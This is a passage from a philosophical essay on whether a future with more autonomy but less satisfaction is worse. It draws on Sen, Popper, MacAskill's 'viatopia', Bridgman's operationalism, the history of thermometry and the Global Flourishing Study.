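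But the critic can ask why "we" shouldn't include the people in B. They know B from the inside, and might still prefer it however much they learned about A. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls this kind of failure to converge a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Smith expected all fully rational people to converge, and thought that there would be no moral facts if they didn't. Lewis expected less convergence. He denied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would.

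### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith had been inclined to accept a theory of this kind, and his essay explains what came to bother him about it. People have desires, habits and principles that often conflict, not a set of values written down in their heads that we could imagine leaving alone while giving them more knowledge. The theory therefore needs some procedure for turning those desires, habits and principles into a coherent set of values. We can't check the procedure by asking whether it preserved a person's true values, because on this theory her true values are whatever the procedure produces.

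Different procedures may give different results. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to think that nothing else is as good. Someone who now cares about other things learns that the machine would change her mind too. It might show her something she has been missing, or just get her addicted. What is valuable for her may depend on whether her ideal self has used the machine, and the theory leaves that open.

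B raises the same difficulty even if we require an informed judge to have lived in both futures, which seems fair. Suppose people who spend ten years in A and then ten in B end up preferring A, while people who live in them in the opposite order end up preferring B. Both groups have lived in both futures, and they disagree because of the order.

Carlsmith doubts that more information would remove such differences. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing around tiny machines. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. The being tells him that this choice would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain to him what is appealing about its own ideal. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has understood something precious or has turned into an alien. And if we can't work out what to want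 for its own sake from the facts we know now, he sees no reason to think that we could do so by knowing all the facts.

So a person has to decide which procedure to trust. She could use the one she favours now, but she may be torn between several, and some people favour procedures that would lock in their ignorance. She could try to use the one her ideal self would choose, but she needs a procedure to find out who her ideal self is. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that people who had gone through a procedure would approve of it, because people brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing.

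The speaker will probably want the judges of A and B to think for themselves, free from pressure, and most of us would agree with her. But that requirement builds some respect for autonomy into the test that was supposed to show whether autonomy matters. Her critic might prefer judges who have known long periods of deep contentment, which would build his own values into the test too.

Carlsmith's most hopeful reply is that the choice of procedure may not matter much. Perhaps most reasonable procedures give similar results, and we can tolerate some vagueness where they don't. For example, he thinks hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. This resembles ranking futures by unanimity, with procedures in place of weights. If people would prefer one future to another under every admissible procedure, then that future is determinately better, and nobody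 has to pick one procedure. But the speaker still has to use her values to say which procedures are admissible.

A commenter on the essay suggested proceeding in small steps. People would first fix the most obvious defects in their situation, such as the danger of extinction, and then let their slightly wiser selves choose the next step. The commenter thought each step would still involve value judgements, and that asking what an ideal self would want is a useful rule of thumb but a poor definition of "good". Some writers would entrust these choices to a whole society designed for reflection. Carlsmith himself came to think that people must at some point choose what to value, and that they can't avoid the choice by appealing to what an imaginary self would prefer.

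Whichever account she adopts, the speaker can mean something by "B is worse" that might turn out to be false, which the semantic objection denied. She still has to meet the epistemic objection. To know that she is right on Boyd's account, she would need to know how human goods support one another in a society that nobody has observed. On Lewis's, she would need to know what people would want after a kind of reflection that nobody has completed. She can ask people who have left a strict religious order or a controlling family which life they prefer, and many will say that they would never go back, but they are a self-selected group.

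## Comparing futures without knowing the best one

The speaker has never said what the best possible future would be like. Her critic may ask how she can tell that B falls short if she can't describe a society in which people have all the autonomy they should. She can answer that she only said B falls short of A, and a person may be able to compare two futures without knowing anything about a third.

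### Sen on paintings and mountains

Amartya Sen has made the best-known case for this answer. Many political philosophers start by asking what a perfectly just society would be like. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argues that people choosing between two policies don't need to know this, and that knowing it wouldn't be enough to settle their choice. Learning that the Mona Lisa is the most perfect picture in the world, for example, doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. In a 2006 article, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, he adds that we can compare Kanchenjunga with Mont Blanc without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain.

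Even someone who knew the ideal would need a way to combine shortfalls before ranking other societies by how close they come to it, because a society can fall short in several ways at once. Suppose the best possible future scores 10 for both satisfaction and autonomy. Future A, which scored 7 for satisfaction and 6 for autonomy, falls short by 3 and 4. Future C, which scored 9 and 4, falls short by 1 and 6. If we add the shortfalls, A and C are equally far from the ideal, at 7 points each. If we measure the straight-line distance on a graph, A is closer, at 5 against about 6.1. If we add the shortfalls but count satisfaction double, C is closer, at 8 against 10. The speaker would still have to decide how much each value matters, just as she did before she knew the ideal.

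An option can also resemble the best one without being nearly as good. Sen's example is someone who prefers red wine to white but likes either better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is. Similarly, half a bridge is more like a whole bridge than a ferry is, but the ferry is more useful for crossing the river.

There may be no best future. With the weights the speaker thought admissible, A and C both beat B, but neither beats the other. None of the three is best, yet she knows enough to reject B. Sen, in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option maximal if no other available option is better, and argues that people can finish reasoning about a choice without finding a best option.

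People who disagree about the ideal may still agree about some comparisons. In his 2009 book, Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla made it. An economic egalitarian would give it to Bob and a libertarian to Carla, while a utilitarian might favour Anne. Sen thinks that serious, impartial arguments support all three claims. But all three theorists would presumably agree that burning the flute would be worse than giving it to any of the children.

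### What the mountains take for granted

Bénicourt (2010) points out in *Unlocatable Justice* that anyone who compares two mountains already knows what to measure. With justice, people disagree about whether to measure liberty, collective happiness or something else. So Sen's mountain example shows that the speaker doesn't need to know the best future, but not that she can do without a criterion, because height is a criterion. To show that she can do without one, she has to rely on clear cases.

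Sen's partial answer is that people can agree something is wrong without agreeing on the main reason. Some critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq objected that the United Nations had not agreed to it, others that governments had misinformed their citizens, and others that it would bring more violence. They didn't have to rank these objections to conclude that the invasion was a mistake. Bénicourt replies that people with different ideas of justice may not agree about famine any more than they do about income tax. Their agreement isn't guaranteed, but far more people condemn famine than support any particular tax rate.

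Some comparisons do depend on a perfect standard. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, contrasts height with purity. One sample of water is purer than another if it is closer to being completely pure, but nothing could be completely tall. Autonomy looks more like height, since we can agree that a householder has more of it than a prisoner without knowing what complete autonomy would be. Equality is more like purity, but knowing the perfect case may not help much in comparing the others. We all know what equal shares are, but different measures of inequality can still give different answers about which of two countries is more unequal.

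Estlund also observes that people call slavery unjust, not merely less just than something else. Someone who only ranked societies could never call it unjust. He thinks such verdicts are among our best evidence about justice, and that a theorist who did without them could make fewer comparisons too.

But we can draw a line between just and unjust societies without knowing which society is best. Estlund notes that the philosopher John Rawls, whom Sen presents as the leading theorist of perfect justice, thought an arrangement could be "just through and through" and still not be the best just arrangement. Laura Valentini complains more generally that most of Sen's criticisms either misrepresent Rawls's approach or have little consequence.

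### Popper on removing evils

The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should fight the greatest and most urgent evils instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. He called this piecemeal engineering, and contrasted it with utopian engineering, in which planners rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the rise of fascism, including in his native Austria, and the war that followed prompted him to write the book.

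Popper thought people could agree more easily about evils they can see than about an ideal society nobody has lived in. He also thought people have no rational way to settle disputes about the ideal, so those who set out to build it end up using force. *The Politics of Democracy*, a review from 1951, quotes his warning that a blueprint for the whole of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Small reforms are also easier to correct. A government that changes only its unemployment insurance can see what happens and change it back, but if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

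Popper's reformer can work without a blueprint, but he does need to recognise evils. He can recognise hunger as an evil without any view about autonomy, but this is harder with slavery. Suppose a master feeds his slaves well and never beats them, and they are content. Most of us would still call their slavery an evil, but it is difficult to explain why without mentioning that they don't run their own lives. That explanation already relies on autonomy, the speaker's undefined value.

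Sen's comparisons rely on values in the same way. He notes that even a famine is an injustice only if somebody could have prevented it, so we can't detect the injustice just by observing that people are starving. He and Popper claimed only that we could do without an ideal, not that we could do without values. So the critic can't avoid words like "autonomy" by promising to deal only with evils.

Piecemeal reform could even lead to B. Officials might notice that many people choose bad pensions, and take over that decision. Then they might notice how much misery comes from unsuitable marriages and dangerous jobs, and take over those decisions too. Each reform would remove a visible evil and raise satisfaction, without anyone needing a blueprint. A reformer would object only if he also counted the loss of these choices as an evil. Popper would have objected, since he described an open society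 as one in which individuals face personal decisions. But he couldn't have relied on complaints from the people in B to learn that something had gone wrong.

### Measuring a future by gambles

Most past societies contained serious wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, that many people at the time didn't recognise, including some of the victims. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill draw on this history in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could change society. They argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still miss most of the value it could have had.

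Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. Extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. The best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A gamble with probability p of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of p, so a future exactly as good as this gamble also has a value of p. They call a future near-best if its value is at least 0.9, and mostly great if it is at least 0.5. Having a future with a value below 0.5 for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

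This gives "twice as good" an exact meaning, but somebody still has to judge which gambles are better than which futures. Suppose the speaker thinks that A is as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and that B is as good as a 40% chance, so she values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Her critic might value A at 0.5 and B at 0.7. Both are using the definition correctly, but it only converts their judgements about what is better into numbers, so it can't show which of them is right.

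Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar case, a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives. They give it values of 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 on three different moral views. Someone who found the three views equally likely could average these to get about 0.53. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views, a choice of scale they call "entirely arbitrary".

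Their definition also requires that any two prospects can be compared, and they acknowledge that some moral views deny this. If the speaker thinks that A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a gamble with any chance between 50% and 70%, then A has no single value. It also isn't clear that gambles are easier to judge than futures. Estlund thinks that a lottery between two societies can't be more or less just than a society, and that someone who wants to know how much more just one society is than another might as well judge that directly. The speaker may feel the same about B. To decide whether B is better than a coin toss that could end in extinction, she has to consider how much better than B the best feasible future would be, which is what the gamble was meant to measure.

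Sen's point about Everest still holds on this scale, because the best feasible future only sets the unit. If the speaker replaced it with a more familiar future worth 0.8 on the old scale, A's value would become 0.75 and B's 0.5, and A would still be one and a half times as good as B. She needs a view about the best future only to say how much there is left to gain.

### How one flaw could cost most of the value

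Moorhouse and MacAskill think even their common-sense utopia could leave a great deal to gain. People there might own conscious digital beings as people now own software, which might be a grave wrong even if the beings enjoyed their work. Another future, an extreme version of B, might consist of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. That future would be nearly worthless if autonomy and growth are essential to a good life. But if only experience matters, people who chose rich lives full of striving would be wasting resources that could have supported happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which view is right. They think there is often no safe option that would be great on most reasonable views.

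They suggest a simple model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth, its average score is 0.77, but its value is only about 0.04. If each of the five scores is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a future that beats three quarters of the others has a value of about 0.034, and one that beats 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48. The first has only about 7% of the value of the second.

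Whether to multiply depends on what makes a future better. If we multiply satisfaction by autonomy, A scores 42, B scores 16 and C scores 36. A scores higher than C, although neither was determinately better when we took weighted averages. Someone who thinks that contentment makes up for a lack of autonomy would have no reason to multiply. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers can't be negative.

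Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that doesn't depend on multiplying. If value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value instead has an upper limit, one good galaxy could be almost enough, but they argue that most theories of this kind are demanding in another way. If we total the good and bad things separately and cap each total, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its value because one part in 10²² was bad. They admit that a theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap would be easier to satisfy, but they find such theories implausible for other reasons.

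In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse conceded that their way of scoring futures has a "missing mood". A future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value sounds barren, but it might be far better than the world today, and the joy and freedom in it would be real. A reader objected to the essay's comparison of a near-best future to an island that an expedition hopes to reach. According to the essay, we will probably miss the island, so the reader would rather improve the ship and keep it moving towards better waters.

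### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill agrees that we shouldn't steer towards one fixed idea of a perfect society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes that we aim for a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still see that a good education will help.

MacAskill rejects utopianism because its record is poor. Each generation has been confident in its vision of a perfect society, and many of those visions look dreadful to us. He objects to piecemeal reform because he expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field, to bring many huge problems at once. People will then need some way of deciding which problems matter most. For example, they may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to gain wisdom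 and security.

He compares piecemeal reformers to climbers who always take the next step uphill and may end up on top of a foothill. An ideal may be most useful for avoiding this mistake. In *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (Crooked Timber, 2010), Ingrid Robeyns argues that people who theorise about imperfect societies do need a theory of the ideal one. They don't seem to need it for a single comparison, but they might need it to see that an improvement now would rule out a larger one later. Popper isn't quite MacAskill's opponent here, since he allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind.

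To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows an idea from Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their goals. They could still want what Rawls called primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want, such as income and basic liberties. We don't know what the best future is, so MacAskill suggests looking for things that would help a society whatever future its people wanted. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time.

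### Whether the waystation favours some destinations

MacAskill also posted the essay on a forum, where David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. One possible answer, from the example of the teenager, is that it is often easier to see what would help with many goals than to choose one. But she can't see what would help without some idea of what her goals might be. If she is going to be a ballet dancer, she may have to give up other options to start training early enough.

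The forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, and a society has a 60% chance of leading to a future like A and a 40% chance of leading to one like B. If A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0, the society's expected value is 0.54, so it qualifies. If A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.9, its expected value is 0.48, so it doesn't. We therefore couldn't confirm that a society was a viatopia without some view about which futures are good, though we might have evidence that it would do well on many such views.

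The listed goods help with many goals, but not equally with all of them. In 1973 Thomas Nagel made this objection to Rawls's primary goods, which he thought were less useful to people whose ideal of life depends on a particular kind of community. A monastic order might see material abundance as a danger. Someone who believes that a sacred text has already revealed the right values may not want a society that keeps re-examining them. Even people who like keeping options open don't want to keep every option, and few of us would regret making it impossible to bring back slavery.

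Sen (2008), in a lecture also called *The Idea of Justice*, objects that people differ in how well they can turn primary goods into good lives. A disabled person may be able to do much less than someone else with the same income. Societies probably differ in this way too, so two equally rich societies might not be equally well placed to reach a good future.

A reader called Simon suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to a viatopia. Toby Ord, who had worked with MacAskill on an earlier version of the idea, replied that a market can reach a point where nobody could gain without someone else losing, even while billions remain poor. Whether such a society is on track depends on how much their poverty matters. Mathers noted that the list doesn't mention concentrations of power or wealth, which he thought we would probably want to avoid.

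Wei Dai, another reader, doubted that better arguments would win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought we would need a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, and that it would have to convince everyone. Theories that define value as what people would want on reflection also have to specify a procedure for reflecting, and MacAskill's society would have to choose one in practice. But we can recognise some bad procedures, such as jailing everyone who disagrees with the government, without knowing which procedure is best.

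MacAskill's proposal gives the speaker a reason to prefer A that doesn't require autonomy to be good in itself. If the people in A are making a mistake, they can notice it and change course, whereas people in B may have lost the habit of making decisions. Her critic might accept this reason, because he could be wrong about satisfaction. But it would no longer apply if everyone had finished reflecting and settled on B, or if the authorities in B were better at correcting mistakes than the people in A.

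## Whether a value needs a measure

Officials in A or B can correct a mistake about autonomy only if they can discover it. The critic may say that they would have to measure autonomy to do so, or even that the word has no meaning until somebody can measure what it stands for. Bridgman, the physicist who proposed operational definitions, once took this view of every concept, including length and time.

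Bridgman had met the problem in his own laboratory at Harvard, where he studied matter under extreme pressure. According to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. Einstein's theory of relativity had unsettled him too. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein asked how anybody would tell, and showed that observers moving relative to one another would get different answers. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for this if they had asked how they actually compared the times of distant events.

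### Rulers, light signals and starlight

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". For Bridgman, "length" means the procedure used to measure it. To measure a house lot, for example, a surveyor lays a rod along the ground, marks where it ends, moves the rod up to the mark and starts again, counting as she goes.

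She would need another procedure for a large estate. She could measure one base line with a tape, sight distant points from both ends of it, and work out the other distances from the angles. She would then be relying on light, and assuming that it travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. Physicists can find the distance to the moon by timing how long light takes to get there and back. A signal would take too long to return from a remote star, so astronomers estimate the star's distance by comparing how bright it looks with how bright stars of its type usually are.

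Bridgman said that, strictly speaking, different operations give different concepts, and each should have its own name. We can use the single word "length" because the results agree wherever two methods can measure the same object. But this agreement only makes the word convenient, and more accurate instruments might one day show that the results differ. He thought that saying a star is 100,000 light years away is an entirely different kind of statement from saying a goal post is 100 metres away.

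Bridgman also held that a question has no meaning if no operation could answer it. The mathematician William Clifford had wondered whether everything, including rulers, might change size as the solar system moves through space. Nobody could ever detect such a change, so on Bridgman's view the question was meaningless. Bridgman expected many philosophical and social questions to fail the same test, and he thought popular discussions of morality needed much reform. Ayer was less demanding, since he required only that some observation count for or against a statement.

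An investigator looking for autonomy could count the decisions people make for themselves, see what happens to those who refuse an order, or ask people how free they feel. Bridgman would say that these procedures define three different concepts, and that we call them all "autonomy" only out of habit.

### Past the range of the instruments

Bridgman's best point for the critic is that a concept doesn't automatically extend to new situations. He wrote that physical concepts are "undefined and meaningless in regions as yet untouched by experiment". Physicists can easily write an equation containing a distance inside an electron, because there is no smallest number, but they may have no way to measure it. They can't tell from the language alone that they have gone too far, because, as Bridgman later put it, "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff".

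The same could happen with autonomy. We can ask people today whether they chose their own jobs, and the answers usually make sense. Suppose people in the distant future share their memories and moods so thoroughly that nobody can say whose idea anything was. The question about jobs would no longer have a clear answer, but "these people lack autonomy" would still be a good English sentence, and someone might say it without noticing the change.

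Bridgman proposed choosing new operations that agree with the old ones wherever both work. Chang thinks people can also extend a concept in other ways, and his example is the potter Josiah Wedgwood. In the eighteenth century Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boiled away in them and glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, so he used the shrinkage as his measure and set zero at red heat, which was already too hot for a mercury thermometer. His scale therefore did not overlap with the mercury scale.

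Under Bridgman's original doctrine, Wedgwood had created a new concept. Nobody was content with that, including Wedgwood, who used the expansion of silver to link his scale to Fahrenheit and calculated that his air-furnace reached 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell found some of Wedgwood's results incredible because they implied that the melting point of silver was 4½ times higher than red heat. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel or draught.

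Daniell didn't need a better thermometer to see that Wedgwood's numbers were wrong, because he knew roughly how fires heat things, and this gave "temperature" enough meaning inside a kiln. The speaker can extend "autonomy" to B in a similar way, because its people still have jobs, homes and spouses that somebody chooses. She has much less basis for extending it to people who share their memories and moods. Bridgman's warning gives her a good reason to be careful here, even if she rejects his account of meaning.

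### Why philosophers gave up the doctrine

Most philosophers rejected that account. One reason, which the philosopher Donald Gillies emphasised, is that if a procedure defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured rats' hunger by the time since their last feeding. This is sensible for healthy rats, but a man with stomach flu may eat nothing all day and not be hungry. We can tell that this measure fails for him only because we know something about hunger besides the time since a meal. Tolman never denied that hunger is a feeling, and later psychologists treated such definitions as provisional research tools.

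Suppose the authorities in B define autonomy as the number of choices a person makes each day, then offer everyone 200 kinds of breakfast cereal and a new menu every hour. Autonomy, by their definition, would rise sharply. The speaker would object that they are measuring the wrong thing, and her critic would probably agree. But under Bridgman's doctrine, the speaker and her critic could say only that the authorities have given an old name to a new concept.

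A second difficulty is that physicists need concepts they can't measure directly. They calculate the stress deep inside a solid body, for example, where they can't put an instrument. When Bridgman complained that Einstein's general theory of relativity had abandoned the operational point of view, Einstein answered that a physical theory doesn't need a separate test for each of its assertions. Bridgman himself accepted concepts like internal stress as long as the theory connected with measurement somewhere. The critic could accept autonomy on the same terms, but that would help the speaker only if she had a theory that used autonomy to explain or predict something, perhaps who would leave B if the border opened.

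The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule, under which each measuring procedure defines its own concept, would fill science with endless concepts of length, temperature and everything else. Under the rule, a nurse who took one patient's temperature by mouth and another's by ear couldn't say which had the higher fever. Hempel thought that scientists aim for a simple, unified account of the world and often have to change their measuring procedures as their theories improve. Bridgman replied that scientists have to show that two procedures measure the same thing, not assume it. That is fair, but scientists can't ask whether two procedures measure the same thing if the rule already defines them as measuring different things.

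Bridgman was also unclear about what counted as an operation. He included mental operations, to cover mathematics, and "paper-and-pencil" operations such as calculation. The physicist Henry Margenau pointed out that the doctrine then rules out almost nothing, but that it rules out far too much if only laboratory procedures count. The critic has the same problem. If mental operations count, the speaker already has one, because she can picture a prisoner and a householder and judge which has more say over his life.

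Bridgman gradually moderated his view. In 1938 he admitted that his remark about concepts being synonymous with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said that he had "created a Frankenstein", and that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it made a simple habit of mind sound like a dogma. In 1959 he could not understand how he had ever hoped to analyse human thought so thoroughly that no new idea could catch him out. By then he recommended only that people look at what they do when they use a concept. The speaker can accept that advice without having a measure.

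### Hotter and colder before thermometers

People can use a concept long before they can measure it, as they did with temperature. They knew that boiling soup was hotter than snow before anyone had a thermometer. By the seventeenth century they also had thermoscopes, in which a fluid expanded and contracted to show that one thing was hotter than another, but not by how much. To put numbers on a scale, they needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature.

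They had trouble finding any. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of that name, lists some of the candidates, including the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person can hold a hand still. Even boiling water proved unreliable. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water almost constantly for four weeks to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

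People needed fixed points to make a thermometer, so they could not use a thermometer to check whether a point was fixed. They used a thermoscope instead, and trusted it because its fluid generally rose when things felt hotter. If the fluid had dropped whenever somebody moved the instrument from a snowdrift to a fireside, they would have blamed the instrument. People could therefore use what they felt to correct the first instruments, but only where the differences were large.

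People could also use the instruments to correct their feelings. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both into lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows the same reading throughout the lukewarm water, and we conclude that the feelings in our hands were wrong. Under what Chang calls the "principle of respect", people begin by trusting sensation and keep as much of that trust as they reasonably can, but they may overrule sensation. He uses "epistemic iteration" for the longer process in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

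Sensation was too coarse to settle every disagreement between thermometers. The NYU notes compare three thermometers marked to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, and no one can feel which is right. In the nineteenth century the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same type. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers containing air of different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they gave the true temperature.

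### What could play the part of felt heat

People could use their judgments about particular cases to test a measure of autonomy, as they used felt heat to test measures of temperature. They can reject any measure that gives a prisoner more autonomy than a householder, as they would have rejected a thermoscope whose reading fell near a fire. A measure might also correct some of their judgments. A woman who has just left prison may feel wonderfully free in a hostel with a ten o'clock curfew, while a man who has just lost his own house feels caged there. Like the two hands, they are reacting partly to where they were before. A list of what the hostel lets its residents decide would show that both have the same freedoms.

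But besides causing feelings, heat melts butter and expands mercury and air, so scientists could build different instruments and check whether they agreed. Autonomy has observable effects too. We can find out who signs the lease, who may quit a job, and what happens to people who disobey, and check whether these indications agree. It is much harder to name an independent effect that would show that A is *better* than B. If the speaker has ranked them wrongly, she may have only other value judgements to check her ranking against. The temperature example therefore gives more support to her claim that B has less autonomy than to her claim that B is worse.

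Temperature also means the same thing for everybody. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) applies Chang's account to measures of quality of life, and points out that the meaning of "quality of life", unlike that of "temperature", can't be standardised. Suppose a pianist and a retired miner both develop stiff fingers. The pianist says this has ruined her life, and the miner says it hardly matters to his. Both could be right, whereas if they disagreed about the temperature of the room, at least one of them would be wrong.

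Autonomy might also only ever be a matter of more and less, as temperature was when people had thermoscopes but no thermometers. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* traces how temperature became a quantity, and relates this to a dispute among psychologists over whether mental attributes have quantities at all. If people can only ever say "more autonomous" and "less autonomous", the speaker won't have the rough idea of size she needs to weigh B's lost autonomy against its extra satisfaction.

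### A measure of flourishing

Flourishing is as hard to define as autonomy, but a large group of researchers is trying to measure it. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, with samples designed to be nationally representative. The researchers plan to survey people every year for five years. Their working definition is that people flourish to the extent that "all aspects of a person's life are good", including the community and surroundings in which they live.

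The flourishing score is the average of 12 answers, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Subject | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; how happy the person usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can always give up some happiness now for more later |
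| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they want |
| Financial security | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing |

Across all the countries, the average was about 7.0 for people aged 18 to 49 and rose to 7.36 for those aged 80 or over. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had found a U-shape, in which the young and the old did better than the middle-aged. VanderWeele and colleagues think the young are now doing worse than they used to. Married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People who went to religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never went. These comparisons don't show what causes what, since happier people may also find it easier to stay married.

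The order of the countries will surprise anyone who expects the richest to come first. It also depends on whether the two questions about financial security count:

| Country | Score without financial questions | Place | Score with financial questions | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.47 | 1 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Brazil | 7.63 | 9 | 7.02 | 15 |
| India | 7.43 | 12 | 6.87 | 19 |
| United States | 7.18 | 15 | 7.11 | 12 |
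| Sweden | 7.04 | 18 | 7.10 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 6.88 | 20 | 6.79 | 20 |
| Japan | 5.93 | 22 | 5.89 | 22 |

India and Sweden change places because their people gave very different answers about money. The averages in the table imply that Indians scored about 4.1 on the two financial questions and Swedes about 7.4. India ranks above Sweden if those questions make up less than about 10.5% of the total, and below it if they make up more. They make up two twelfths of the full index, or nearly 17%. Indonesia comes first and Japan last with or without the financial questions, so the unanimity rule would keep those two verdicts and drop the one about India and Sweden.

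Even the steadier verdicts need careful reading, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lists as rankings. But they argue that a habit of choosing middle numbers doesn't fully explain Japan's low scores, since the pattern also appears when they reduce the answers to two categories.

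### What the questions take for granted

More research may not settle which list is right. VanderWeele and colleagues deliberately leave open whether financial security is part of flourishing (a terminal value) or only a cause of it (an instrumental value). They could interview another million people and learn much more precisely how Indians and Swedes feel about their bills without learning whether security is good in itself.

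The researchers do take a view on the other five subjects. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that people nearly everywhere want each of them and seek each for its own sake. This is a plausible reason for including them in the index, but it is also a judgement about what has terminal value, and the researchers had to make it before they could calculate any scores.

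The index leaves out autonomy. The wider survey covers freedom, but none of the index's 12 questions is about who makes a person's decisions. A woman in B whose advisers chose her job and her husband might truthfully give the highest answer to all 12. B could easily score above A, and the critic might take this as proof that B is better, but the researchers themselves say that no assessment will ever fully measure flourishing. If they added two questions about autonomy, A might overtake B, as Sweden overtook India, but they would first have to decide that autonomy belongs in the index.

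Ohnesorge (2025) writes in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that a growing number of philosophers think a measure of something like flourishing can be both sound and politically legitimate if the choices behind it match the values of its stakeholders. He argues that they have failed to support the basic premise of this view. The view would also be hard to apply in the present dispute, since the people of A might insist on questions about autonomy and the people of B might find them pointless.

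People can also criticise the questions already in the index. A vain and brutal man may sincerely give himself 10 out of 10 for always acting to promote good, though anyone who knows him can see that the score is wrong. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that people may misjudge themselves and that a survey is better at capturing how people see their lives than how their lives actually are.

The scores are still useful because they can give evidence for or against Boyd's expectation that human goods support one another. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, an analysis of the same 202,898 people, found that most of the 12 answers tend to rise and fall together, although the strength of the links differs a good deal between countries. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning in their lives, an exception that someone who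 assumed all good things go together might not have looked for.

### When people adopt the measure as the value

A measure can also change what people care about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happened with American law schools. Students used to choose between schools with different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor local communities, and to choose well they had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Then the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, mainly by the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

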